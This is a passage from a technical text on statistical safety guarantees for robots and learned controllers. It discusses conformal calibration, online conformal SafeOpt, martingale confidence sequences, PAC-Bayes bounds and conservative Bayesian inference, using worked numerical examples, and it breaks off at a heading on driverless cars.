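Calibration can widen or narrow a GP's intervals to correct them. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) used a GP to learn the part of a simulated system that a linear model left out. With the squared exponential kernel, the nominal 95% intervals contained only 34% of test points. A rougher Matérn kernel raised coverage to 74.5%, but its predictions were less accurate.

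Their remedy multiplies the GP's variance by the smallest factor of at least 1 that makes the intervals cover 95% of a validation set. During exploration, coverage was 37% for the first three rounds and 100% from the fourth, when the GP had 1,000 training points. No constraint violations occurred in any round, but the intervals were least reliable at the start, when a robot would depend on them most.

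A single multiplier can also make some intervals wider than necessary. If a GP's intervals are too narrow near its training data and too wide far away, the multiplier that corrects the first error makes the second worse. Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, keep the GP's mean but calculate the interval widths with a second set of length scales. They choose these length scales to make the intervals as narrow as possible on the held-out data while still covering the required share of it.

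The comparison covered seven standard datasets, with each experiment repeated 100 times. The uncalibrated GPs gave 95% intervals that were too wide, and a single multiplier made them 1.4 to 6.5 times narrower on average. Separate length scales made them narrower by a further factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

Capone and colleagues state that coverage lies within 1/(n + 1) of the target, but their proof has a gap. The proof requires length scales that don't depend on the calibration data, whereas the method picks the ones that look best on those data. They argue that a result true for every fixed choice must also hold for the selected one. This doesn't follow, for the same reason that a frequentist bound for one value function fails when the data determine the function. With only a few length scales to choose, the effect is probably small, and in the experiments the calibration error was equal to or slightly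 higher than that of a single multiplier. An engineer who needs the guarantee can choose the length scales on one part of the held-out data and the multiplier on another.

### Rescaling a posterior when the truth is never observed

Conformal prediction needs outcomes to compare with predictions. Nobody observes a violation rate or the true mean of a noisy quantity, so an engineer can't score a credible bound on them in this way. Syring and Martin's method, which they introduced in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015), instead changes how strongly the data affect the posterior. In its simplest form, the posterior becomes

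p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ)^ω p(θ),

where ω is called the learning rate. At ω = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and a smaller ω gives a wider posterior. As *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) explains, the learning rate mainly controls the spread of the posterior and therefore the coverage of its credible regions.

To estimate coverage, the algorithm resamples the original dataset many times with replacement, computes a credible region for each resample, and counts how many regions contain the estimate from the original data. It lowers ω if too few do and raises ω if too many do. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that this takes a lot of computation, because every adjustment requires new posteriors for many datasets.

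This works well in the earlier example, where an analyst assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 when it is really 3. A learning rate of 1/9 triples the width of the 95% interval and restores its coverage. Resampling can find this value because the noise level can be estimated from the data.

Resampling fails when a robot has no observed violations. If a thousand trials contain no violations, every resample also contains none, so the estimated violation rate is always zero. Any upper bound lies above zero, so the estimated coverage is 100% whatever ω is. The algorithm would therefore keep raising ω and push the bound towards zero, even though the trials don't support a bound below 0.30%.

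*Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023) avoids searching for ω by using a different loss function, for which ω = 1 gives the right coverage in large samples. Like the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, this result is little help when the data contain few or no violations.

### One width for dry and slippery ground

Coverage can be adequate on average but too low in a dangerous condition. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) simulate a robot that moves normally on most ground but speeds up on slippery patches. The robot's model describes only its motion on normal ground. For each step, they calculate a region that should contain the robot's next state with 90% probability.

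They compare a single multiplier with local calibration, which gives each group of cases its own multiplier. A decision tree groups cases with similar errors, using the robot's speed, its action and a camera view of the ground. They fit the tree on 70% of the calibration data and calculate the multipliers from the rest, which keeps the guarantee valid within each group. The next table gives the range over four maps, with 30 planning runs per map.

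| Method | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Runs that reached all goals safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90% | 6% | 0–33% |
| One multiplier | 100% | 62–72% | 0% |
| Local multipliers | 91% | 91–94% | 100% |

On normal ground, the single multiplier produced regions 41 to 53 times as large as necessary, so every plan, safe or unsafe, appeared to end in a collision. On slippery ground, its regions were too small. The local regions were at most 15% larger than necessary, although their calibration data came only from the other three maps.

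This success depends on the camera. When Marques and Berenson removed the view of the ground, the regions on normal ground were again nearly 60 times too large. A robot must be able to distinguish wet floor from dry to give them separate multipliers. A known theorem also shows that engineers with finite data can't keep dividing the cases until each has its own guarantee, unless the region includes everything. Each group also needs its own held-out cases, 9,999 of them for δ = 0.0001.

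The guarantee covers one step, and a run took about 170 to 280 steps. At 90% coverage, the robot would leave its predicted region in roughly 17 to 28 of those steps. Leaving the region is usually harmless, because there may be no obstacle nearby, but it means the 90% doesn't limit collisions per run. The evidence for such a limit is 120 runs without a collision, which gives a Clopper–Pearson bound of 2.5% on the probability of a collision per run, for an equal mix of the four maps.

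### Predicting where a person will be

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, calibrate at a much stricter level, δ = 0.01%. Their robot arm works near a person and stops if the two might collide. From two seconds of video, a neural network predicts the positions of 13 of the person's joints at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds, and a covariance matrix for each position. The score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, divided by the largest standard deviation in any direction. They calculate a separate multiplier at this level for each joint and moment.

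The data come from Human3.6M, a collection of recorded human movement. Five people's recordings were used to train the network, half of a sixth person's recordings to set the multipliers, and a seventh person's to test them. The table compares the results with an industrial standard that assumes a person can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction.

| Method | Joint positions missed | Predictions with any miss | Median volume | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
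|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial standard | 0.0005% | 0.29% | 0.686 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Network's own widths | 0.68% | 18% | 0.011 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |
| Calibrated per joint and moment | 0.016% | 1.3% | 0.090 m³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated per whole prediction | 0.0001% | 0.046% | 0.413 m³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The network's own widths assume normally distributed errors, and they missed 68 times as often as the target allows, which shows the danger of extrapolating a model's tail. Calibration removed most of the excess misses and still gave volumes 7.6 times smaller than the standard's, but the miss rate remained 60% above the target. The version calibrated on whole predictions failed 4.6 times as often as it should have.

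One likely reason is that the calibration data came from one person and the test data from another, so the cases weren't exchangeable. The calibration cases also overlap, because consecutive predictions share 49 of their 50 input frames. At 25 frames per second, 9,999 overlapping cases take less than seven minutes to record, while 9,999 separate ones would take almost seven hours. Thumm and colleagues adjust for this overlap when they estimate the failure rate on the test data, but not when they set the multipliers.

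A missed joint position is dangerous only if the robot then touches the person. To estimate how often this happens, the 436 failed predictions from the test were replayed at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot. Four led to a dangerous contact. Combined with the rate of failed predictions, this gives at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour at 99.999% confidence, just under the relevant safety standard's limit of 10⁻⁶. According to the paper, certification requires meeting this limit and also has hardware and software requirements.

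The 99.999% figure is less secure than it sounds, because the billions of placements show how often these 436 failures would cause harm, but not whether another person would move in ways that produce worse failures. It also depends on the assumption that someone is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. In trials with a real robot arm, the arm always stopped before the person could reach it.

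### When the policy changes its own data

Using a calibrated bound to choose a robot's actions can invalidate the bound. Suppose engineers calibrate the clearance bound on runs of a cautious policy, then train a faster policy that goes wherever the bound permits. The new policy visits different states, and people may react to it differently, so the old runs are no longer exchangeable with the new ones, even if nothing else has changed.

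Selecting among actions makes this worse. Suppose a planner considers 20 actions that are all unsafe, and the bound wrongly passes each with an independent probability of 5%. The probability that at least one passes is 64%, and the planner will then choose an unsafe action. A bound that is right for 95% of actions can therefore be wrong much more often for the actions the planner chooses, because it chooses only from those that pass.

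Small changes matter most when δ is small. If 1% of runs occur under a new condition where the bound always fails, a failure rate of 5% rises to about 6%, but a failure rate of 0.01% rises to about 1%, a hundredfold increase.

Thumm and colleagues use a monitor that flags camera images and movements unlike the training data. When it flags an image, the system reuses its earlier prediction, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In the test, the monitor removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions. Engineers can also recalibrate on runs of the new policy, but they have to keep those runs safe without the new bound.

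### Priors learned from related tasks

Data from similar robots can give a new robot a better prior. In *Meta-learning priors for safe Bayesian optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2023) learn the GP for the safety constraint from earlier tuning problems. The kernel is then based on data instead of a guess, but the method has no formal safety guarantee, as Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*.

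Conformal calibration could in principle supply one, with each earlier task counting as a single case. Each task's score would be its largest error, measured in predicted standard deviations. The sample-size limit then applies to tasks, so δ = 5% needs at least 19 earlier tasks and δ = 0.1% needs 999, however many measurements each contains. The new task would also have to be exchangeable with the old ones, which is doubtful if engineers tune a new robot because it differs from its predecessors.

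### Adjusting the width during a run

Online conformal prediction doesn't assume exchangeability and adjusts the bound as results arrive. It widens the bound after a miss and narrows it slightly after each success, which keeps the long-run share of misses near a target even if conditions change.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to SafeOpt. Their algorithm keeps a running total, which they call the excess violation rate, and updates it after every test:

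excess ← excess + η(u − a).

Here u is 1 if the last setting was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is the step size, and a is a number slightly below the permitted share of unsafe tests. The algorithm then chooses β so that a normal variable falls within β standard deviations of its mean with probability equal to the excess. When the excess is 1 or more, β is infinite, and the algorithm may test only settings that engineers already know to be safe.

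Suppose the run has 50 tests, the permitted share is 10%, η is 2 and the excess starts at 0. The formula gives a = 0.071. If the first test is unsafe, the excess rises to 1.86, and the algorithm has to use known safe settings for the next seven tests. At most five of the 50 tests can be unsafe. This limit holds for any constraint function and assumes no kernel, norm limit or prior, provided that the safe starting settings really are safe and each test reveals whether the setting was safe.

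If the measurements are noisy, the algorithm counts a test as unsafe unless the result clears the threshold by a margin. For 25 tests, δ = 10% and normal noise, the margin is 2.6 noise standard deviations. With this margin, the limit on unsafe tests holds with at least 90% probability.

In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave SafeOpt and their online method a length scale three times too long. SafeOpt's share of unsafe tests exceeded 30% for much of the run, while the online method kept its share at or below 30% and found a better setting. With the correct kernel and norm limit, SafeOpt had no unsafe tests in 20 and reached about 83% of the best possible performance. The online method, which was permitted up to two unsafe tests, reached 84.5%. So engineers who know the function's complexity gain little from accepting violations.

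The online guarantee is also much weaker than SafeOpt's, which limits the probability of any unsafe test during the run. Safe tests lower the excess, and when it reaches zero, so does β. The algorithm then uses the GP's mean with no safety margin until a test is unsafe. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, one of the paper's test cases, where "unsafe" means a rating below 4 out of 5, but it is unsuitable for a robot arm that could injure someone. A target of 0.1% would make the algorithm much more conservative, but with η = 2 and a starting excess of 0, the proof then holds only for runs of more than 1,500 tests.

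## Frequentist guarantees that use a prior

Another kind of hybrid bound applies directly to the unknown violation rate and needs no held-out data. The engineer chooses a prior, updates it, and uses the posterior to build a bound with a frequentist guarantee for every true value of the rate. A better prior gives a tighter bound, but the guarantee holds even if the prior is bad.

### The prior-posterior ratio

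Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, build such a bound from the ratio of the prior density to the posterior density. For a violation rate θ after t trials, the ratio is

R(θ) = p₀(θ) / pₜ(θ).

It falls below 1 if the trials have made θ more plausible and rises above 1 if they count against it. By Bayes' rule, it also equals the probability of the data averaged over the prior, divided by their probability at θ:

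R(θ) = ∫ P(D | g) p₀(g) dg / P(D | θ).

Suppose θ is the true rate, and take any other rate g. A violation in the next trial multiplies P(D | g)/P(D | θ) by g/θ, and a clean trial multiplies it by (1 − g)/(1 − θ). Violations have probability θ, so the average multiplier is

θ · g/θ + (1 − θ) · (1 − g)/(1 − θ) = g + (1 − g) = 1.

This holds for every g, so it also holds after averaging over the prior. The ratio at the true rate therefore starts at 1, and the next trial leaves it unchanged on average. This makes the ratio a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

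By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and can't go below zero has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Suppose many gamblers start with $1 each, play a fair game, and stop if they reach $20. Because the game is fair, their average fortune can't exceed $1. But if more than 5% of them reached $20, those winners alone would raise the average above $1.

The method keeps every θ whose ratio is below 1/δ, and the largest of these is the upper bound. It excludes the true rate only if the ratio at that rate reaches 1/δ, which happens with probability at most δ however long the trials continue. Statisticians call the resulting series of sets a confidence sequence. The proof assumes that the likelihood is correct, that the engineer chose the prior before seeing the data, and that the prior gives some weight to every possible rate. It doesn't assume that the true rate was drawn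 from that prior.

### What the guarantee costs

For a clean record of n trials, the bound has a simple formula. If m is the probability that the prior gave to a clean record, the ratio at θ is m/(1 − θ)^n, and the upper bound is

U = 1 − (δm)^(1/n).

With a Beta(1, b) prior, m is b/(b + n). For a thousand trials, m is 1/1,001 under the uniform prior and 0.9 under the informative Beta(1, 9000) prior. The next table gives the bounds for records with no violations and with four.

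| 95% upper bound after 1,000 trials | No violations | Four violations |
|---|---|---|
| Credible bound, Beta(1, 9000) prior | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.30% | 0.91% |
| Ratio bound, Beta(1, 9000) prior | 0.31% | 2.12% |
| Ratio bound, uniform prior | 0.99% | 1.82% |

The Clopper–Pearson formula for a clean record is the same with m = 1. No prior can give a clean record a probability above 1, so no prior can bring the ratio bound below 0.30%. When the bound is small, it is approximately

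( ln(1/δ) + ln(1/m) ) / n.

The first logarithm is 3.0 at δ = 5%. The second is a penalty for how poorly the prior predicted the data. It is 6.9 for the uniform prior and 0.1 for the informative one. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) makes the same point for general models, where the logarithm of the data's average probability under the prior determines the size of the confidence set.

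Requiring the guarantee to hold at every true rate raises the bound from 0.03% to 0.30%, the Clopper–Pearson bound. Any increase above 0.30% comes from allowing the auditor to stop at any time. If the true rate is just above 0.99%, the uniform-prior bound is below the true rate after exactly 1,000 trials in only about one in 20,000 tests. The rest of the 5% error allowance covers the other points at which the auditor might have stopped.

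An auditor who extends a failed Clopper–Pearson test, as in the earlier example, raises the error rate from 5% to 7.6%. With the ratio bound, the auditor can check the bound after every trial, continue after a violation and stop as soon as the bound drops below 0.1%, and the total error rate stays within 5%. But the auditor needs more clean trials to certify 0.1%, about 3,300 with the informative prior and 12,400 with the uniform one, compared with 2,995 for a single Clopper–Pearson test.

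The last column of the table shows a case where the informative prior is wrong. That prior gave four violations a very low probability, so its ratio bound is looser there than the uniform prior's.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found the same pattern in simulations: an accurate prior gave the narrowest sets, and a very inaccurate one gave wider sets that still behaved well. They recommend a uniform prior for people with no idea of the truth, but say a riskier prior does relatively little harm. Their main application is sampling without repeats from a finite list, where the set shrinks to the exact answer once every item has been drawn. This would suit a regulator with a fixed list of test scenarios, who could stop partway through and still have a valid bound.

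### A band for functions that survives a wrong prior

*Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (Neiswanger and Ramdas, 2020) applies the ratio to whole functions. The method keeps every function whose ratio of GP prior to GP posterior is below 1/δ, and at each setting the band runs from the lowest to the highest value among those functions. The average multiplier is 1 wherever the next measurement is taken, so an algorithm may choose its tests based on earlier results.

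In their main experiment, Neiswanger and Ramdas drew one function from a GP with a length scale of 1, then analysed noisy measurements of it using a GP with a length scale of 3, which favours much smoother functions. The ordinary 95% posterior band was already narrow and inaccurate after three measurements, and it was still wrong after dozens more. The robust band, which used the same wrong prior, was very wide at first but narrowed as measurements accumulated. They connect the ordinary band's failure to Freedman's and Cox's results on priors over functions.

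They also used both bands to search for a function's minimum. With a wrong prior, the ordinary band made the search overconfident, and the search failed. The robust band reduced this problem. With a correct prior, both searches succeeded, but the search using the ordinary band finished sooner.

The robust band still needs a limit on which functions are possible. The ratio depends only on a function's values at the measured settings, so without such a limit the band would be infinitely wide everywhere else. Engineers could bound the function's RKHS norm by B or its slope by L, but they would again face the difficulty of justifying that bound for a real robot.

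Neiswanger and Ramdas avoided choosing an explicit limit by increasing the prior variance in the numerator of the ratio by 1%. This makes the band finite but weakens the guarantee for rough functions. On a fixed grid of 60 settings, the error limit stays at 5% for functions drawn from the prior, which have a squared norm of about 60, but rises to 72% for a function with a squared norm of 600. The function in the experiment was rougher than functions typical of the prior, so its recovery is encouraging evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

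The other assumption is the noise model. The band still contained the true function when the true noise was half the assumed level, but began to miss it when the noise was double that level. Neiswanger and Ramdas suggest raising the ratio to a power below 1, which works like the learning rate ω in the previous section, and report promising results with a power of 0.75.

If the noise is normal and the engineer applies the power ω to each likelihood before averaging over the prior, the average multiplier stays at or below 1 as long as the true noise standard deviation is at most 1/√ω times the assumed one. A power of 0.75 covers a standard deviation 15% larger than assumed, and a power of 0.25 covers one twice as large. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) uses powered likelihoods to make a GP search less overconfident. In its analysis, lowering the power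 does not always help, because of a term that depends on the RKHS norm.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Unlike the binomial bound, PAC-Bayes bounds stay valid when engineers pick the best of many policies. They put the prior on the policies instead of on the violation rate. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a name for frequentist guarantees in learning theory.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use the following version. The engineer fixes a prior P₀ over policies, collects N independent training environments, and then chooses any other distribution P over policies, called the posterior. It need not come from Bayes' rule. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

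true cost of P ≤ training cost of P + √( ( KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ) / (2N) ).

Both costs are averages over policies drawn from P. The bound holds for all choices of P at once, so the engineer can search for the P that minimises the right-hand side.

KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of ln(P/P₀). If P puts all its weight on one policy that had prior probability w, the divergence is ln(1/w). Choosing one of 50 equally weighted policies therefore adds ln 50, or about 3.9, while choosing one that the prior strongly favoured adds almost nothing. The ratio bound has the same kind of penalty, the logarithm of one over the prior weight on the eventual answer.

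Suppose engineers run 50 policies in the same thousand environments and pick one with no violations. The square-root PAC-Bayes formula bounds its violation rate at 7.4%. A sharper form, which Majumdar and colleagues use for their final results, gives 1.1%. The Clopper–Pearson bound with a Bonferroni correction for 50 policies gives 0.69%, so PAC-Bayes has no advantage when there are few candidates.

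The advantage appears when policies have continuous parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. A Bonferroni correction is then impossible because there are infinitely many candidates. Each policy has zero prior probability, so putting all of P's weight on one policy would make the divergence infinite, and P has to spread its weight over a region. The robot must draw its policy at random from P, and the guarantee covers only the average over such draws. An average violation rate of 0.1% would allow one policy in a hundred to have a rate of 10%.

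*A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) uses martingales and Ville's inequality to obtain PAC-Bayes bounds that hold at every stopping time.

### Robots in new environments

Majumdar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to steer among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The loss was 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. They used 50 simple steering rules, a uniform prior and δ = 1%, and estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 further environments.

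| Training environments | PAC-Bayes bound | Estimated true collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

These bounds are tight enough to be useful, and the method needs no separate test set. Running the chosen policies in another thousand environments would give a Clopper–Pearson bound of about 11%, only slightly lower than the method's 12.1%. With ten continuous parameters and 100 training environments, the bound was 22.4% and the true rate was about 7.5%. For a neural network that grasped objects, the method guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6% after training on 2,000 objects.

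A drone with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% avoided all obstacles in 18 of 20 real-world flights. The guarantee covers the simulated environments from which the engineers drew the training set, so these flights test whether the simulation was realistic. The test is weak because two failures in 20 flights are compatible with failure rates up to 28%.

A PAC-Bayes bound holds even if the prior is wrong, but it assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. Majumdar and colleagues derived a version that allows the new distribution to differ from the training distribution by up to a fixed KL divergence. In their example, the new obstacles tended to be larger, and the permitted divergence was 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, the bound on the collision rate was 19.7%, while the actual rate in the new environments was about 8.2%.

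More data can't remove most of this gap, because the bound covers every distribution within the permitted distance. Even if engineers knew that the training collision rate was exactly 5.5%, the worst permitted distribution would have a rate of 16.8%. The increase is proportionally larger for rare violations, with a known rate of 0.1% becoming 3.2%. Even this modest allowance for change would therefore rule out a certificate at the level the robot's owner wants.

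Recent work has extended PAC-Bayes to other control problems. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) builds stability into the controller's neural network, so the statistical bound only has to cover performance. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026) derives bounds for systems with unknown dynamics. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) criticizes the usual requirement that the cost have a maximum, because the worst possible controller then determines the bound. This matters for costs such as energy use or tracking error, but not for a violation count, which always lies between 0 and 1.

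Pick-to-Learn is an alternative to PAC-Bayes that needs no prior. It trains on a small part of the data and keeps adding the examples that the current controller handles worst. Its bound depends on how many examples it adds. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) found that it gave better results than PAC-Bayes on a linear control problem, even though PAC-Bayes was optimising an objective closer to the final goal. The paper argues that PAC-Bayes relies too much on a possibly conservative bound when it selects policies.

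### PAC-Bayes in reinforcement learning

Earlier work uses the bound to decide how far to trust a prior. *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Milani Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári, 2012) estimates a policy's value function from logged transitions, using a prior and posterior over value functions. The bound starts from the Bellman error, the difference between the value of a state and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It adds a penalty for the posterior's divergence from the prior, subtracts a correction for randomness in the outcomes, and multiplies the total by 1/(1 − γ)².

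Their test used Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. They centred the prior on the value function from the original task and then collected 100 short runs in a changed task. A parameter λ set how much the prior counted. Setting λ to 0 used only the new data, and setting it to 1 gave the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The algorithm chose the λ with the lowest PAC-Bayes bound. The table gives the average squared error over 100 repetitions.

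| Method | Stronger engine | Different reward |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 2.35 | 0.03 |
| Bayesian posterior | 1.03 | 2.38 |
| λ chosen by PAC-Bayes | 1.03 | 0.07 |

The algorithm always chose λ = 1 with the stronger engine, where the old value function was still useful. When the reward was different, the prior was misleading, and λ averaged 0.06. The bound was thus good at comparing estimates, which is easier than certifying one because a bound can rank candidates correctly even when it is far above the true error.

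The factor 1/(1 − γ)² makes certification hard. It is 100 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, consider the earlier bounds useless for the long tasks common in modern reinforcement learning. They bound the return directly instead of going through the Bellman error. For long episodes, their margin is

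r √( τ ( KL + ln(√2/δ) ) / ( T(1 − γ²) ) ),

where r is the largest reward per step, T is the number of episodes, and τ is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the state no longer depends noticeably on where the episode started.

With 1,000 episodes, γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 100 and δ = 5%, the newer bound has a margin of 2.3 if the mixing time τ is 1 and 22.8 if τ is 100, on returns that can range from 0 to 100. The formula of Majumdar and colleagues, applied to whole episodes, gives 23.1 without needing a mixing time. The newer bound is therefore tighter only when the system's state stops depending on its starting point within about 100 steps.

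The mixing time is also the weakest part of the certificate, because Zitouni and colleagues have to estimate it from how quickly rewards lose their correlation. An estimate that is too low makes the bound too tight, so they take the highest of several estimates. Their bounds on a simulated running robot stayed informative even when they used deliberately high values for the mixing time.

Zitouni and colleagues' algorithm, PB-SAC, recomputes the bound during training and uses it to guide learning. It also moves the prior towards the current policy, which keeps the divergence between them small. The PAC-Bayes bound remains valid if the prior is fixed before the episodes used for the next bound are collected, and PB-SAC collects fresh episodes for each update. On four simulated walking and running tasks, PB-SAC performed about as well as the standard algorithm it builds on. Its certificate is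 a lower bound on reward, which Zitouni and colleagues distinguish from safety in the sense of avoiding obstacles.

### Confidence intervals assisted by a prior

For a single test of fixed size, an analyst can also use a prior to choose among the many intervals with correct coverage. In 1963, Pratt proposed picking the interval with the smallest expected width under the prior, while requiring 95% coverage at every true value. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, call this approach "frequentist, assisted by Bayes", or FAB.

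A 95% confidence interval can be built from hypothesis tests by including every value θ that a test with a 5% error rate doesn't reject. For a normal measurement y with standard deviation σ, the usual test rejects θ if y is among the highest 2.5% or the lowest 2.5% of the results expected if θ is the true value. Any other split of the 5% between high and low results also gives correct coverage, even if the split varies with θ. For each θ, Pratt's method chooses the split that is most likely to reject θ if the prior is right. For values of θ far from the prior's centre, nearly all of the 5% then goes to results near the centre, which makes the interval shorter when y lands there.

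Suppose σ is 1 and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5. The usual 95% interval has a width of 3.92. If the measurement falls at the centre of the prior, the FAB interval has a width of 3.29 and the credible interval has a width of 1.75. The FAB interval can't be any shorter, because 3.29 is twice the one-sided quantile of 1.645. Even a perfect prior therefore shortens the usual interval by at most 16%. The credible interval is shorter than the FAB interval because its coverage is allowed to fall below 95% at some true values.

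This method can't lower the upper bound in the robot's certificate, because that bound already allows its whole 5% error on one side. After a thousand trials without a failure, a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval ends at 0.37%, and a prior that favours low rates could at best reduce this to the one-sided bound of 0.30%.

The reduction in width can be larger when there are many related groups with little data in each. Yu and Hoff replace the prior with a distribution estimated from the other groups, and coverage stays exact for each group if its measurements are normally distributed. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (2022) repeats their analysis of radon levels in the homes of 82 counties. The FAB intervals were narrower than the usual ones in 77 counties, and the usual intervals were 30% wider on average. The reduction can exceed 16% because the spread is also uncertain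 when there are few measurements, which makes two-sided quantiles much larger than one-sided ones. A company with many similar robots could use the same method for a graded quantity such as average clearance.

The expected length of Pratt's intervals grows without limit as the true value moves away from the prior's centre, and they don't return to the usual interval even when the data clearly contradict the prior. *Confidence intervals for the normal mean utilizing prior information* (2007) points out these faults and constructs alternatives without them. *Bayes-assisted Confidence Regions* (2024) achieves something similar by using priors with heavier tails than the normal distribution, which lose their influence when the result is surprising.

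*Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) extends the idea to proportions by modifying the textbook and Wilson intervals, among others. Those intervals are least reliable for rates near zero, so the method is a poor fit for certifying rare violations. *FAB-PPI* (2025) combines FAB intervals with predictions from a machine-learning model, for cases where human labels are scarce.

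*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the conformal version, where the scores come from a Bayesian model. Hoff proved in 2023 that scores based on the model's predictive density give intervals with the smallest expected width among conformal methods with the same coverage, if the prior and model are right. When the prior fits the data badly, the intervals keep their coverage but can become much wider than those from ordinary scores.

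## Bounds over a set of priors or hypotheses

After a thousand clean trials, the ratio bound of the previous section can't fall below 0.30%, however good the prior. The informative Beta(1, 9000) prior gives a bound of 0.03%, but an engineer who uses it has to justify the whole distribution. Another kind of hybrid bound lies between the two. The engineer states only the prior knowledge they can justify, then takes the worst-case bound over every prior, or every hypothesis, consistent with it.

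### One claim in place of a whole prior

Researchers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear plants, developed a version called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the robot's engineers can defend only the claim that the violation rate θ is at most ε with probability φ. They don't say how φ is spread below ε or how the remaining 1 − φ is spread above it, so infinitely many priors fit the claim.

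After n clean trials, the posterior probability that θ is at most the limit p is A/(A + B). A is the probability of the clean record averaged over the prior's rates up to p, and B is the same for rates above p. The worst prior makes A as small and B as large as the claim allows. A clean record has probability (1 − θ)^n, which falls as θ rises. A is therefore smallest if all of φ sits at ε, the highest rate the claim permits. The remaining 1 − φ does the most damage just above p, where it counts against the certificate but still makes a clean record as likely as possible. This gives

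confidence = φ(1 − ε)^n / ( φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n ).

With φ = 90%, ε = 0.01% and p = 0.1%, the robot's thousand clean trials raise the confidence from 90% to 95.7%. One defensible prior claim is therefore enough, with these trials, to certify the robot at 95%, although most of that confidence was there before the test.

A conventional prior that fits the same claim gives a much higher figure. Beta(1, 23025) also puts 90% of its weight on rates up to 0.01%, but its shape implies that, before any trials, the chance of the rate exceeding 0.1% is only one in ten billion. The one-in-ten-billion chance comes from the formula for the curve, and nobody has evidence for it.

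The next table shows how the required number of clean trials depends on φ. The last column gives the probability that a policy with a violation rate of exactly 0.1% would pass.

| Prior confidence that θ ≤ 0.01% | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that θ ≤ 0.1% | Chance that a policy at 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 830 | 44% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 3.8% |
| 10% | 5,710 | 0.3% |

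Clopper–Pearson needs 2,995 clean trials, so the conservative method needs fewer only if φ is above about 56%. A more ambitious target helps surprisingly little. Engineers who are 90% confident that the policy never breaks the constraint still need 747 clean trials.

### What the certificate promises

The last column shows that with φ at 90%, a policy just over the limit passes almost half the time, whereas a frequentist certificate would allow at most 5%. The conservative guarantee applies to the policies that pass. If at least 90% of the policies that reach the test meet the 0.01% target, then at least 95% of those that pass have a violation rate of 0.1% or less, however the rates are otherwise distributed. Frequentist tests don't limit the share of granted certificates that are false, and in the PointGoal2 example in the first section, every certificate granted was false.

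The guarantee depends on φ. If only half of the policies really meet the target and the rest are just over the limit, 71% of the policies with a thousand clean trials are within the limit, not 95.7%.

Justifying φ with a track record takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of similar policies meet the target, an engineer would need to test 29 chosen at random and find that all of them do. Establishing a failure rate of 0.01% for one policy requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. In practice φ has to come from long operating histories, from verification of simple backup systems, or from expert judgment.

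The method is stricter than a Beta prior once a violation occurs. If one of the thousand trials contains a violation, the worst place for φ moves from ε to the lowest rate the claim permits, because a very safe policy would hardly ever produce a violation. If that lowest rate is zero, the worst-case confidence drops to zero, and further trials without violations cannot raise it. Engineers therefore add a second claim, a floor on the rate, since hardware can always fail. With a floor of one in a million, the violation lowers the confidence from 95.7% to 2.4%, and returning to 95% takes about 7,660 trials in total, compared with 4,742 for Clopper–Pearson with one violation. The informative Beta prior still certified the policy after four violations in a thousand trials.

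### Driverless cars

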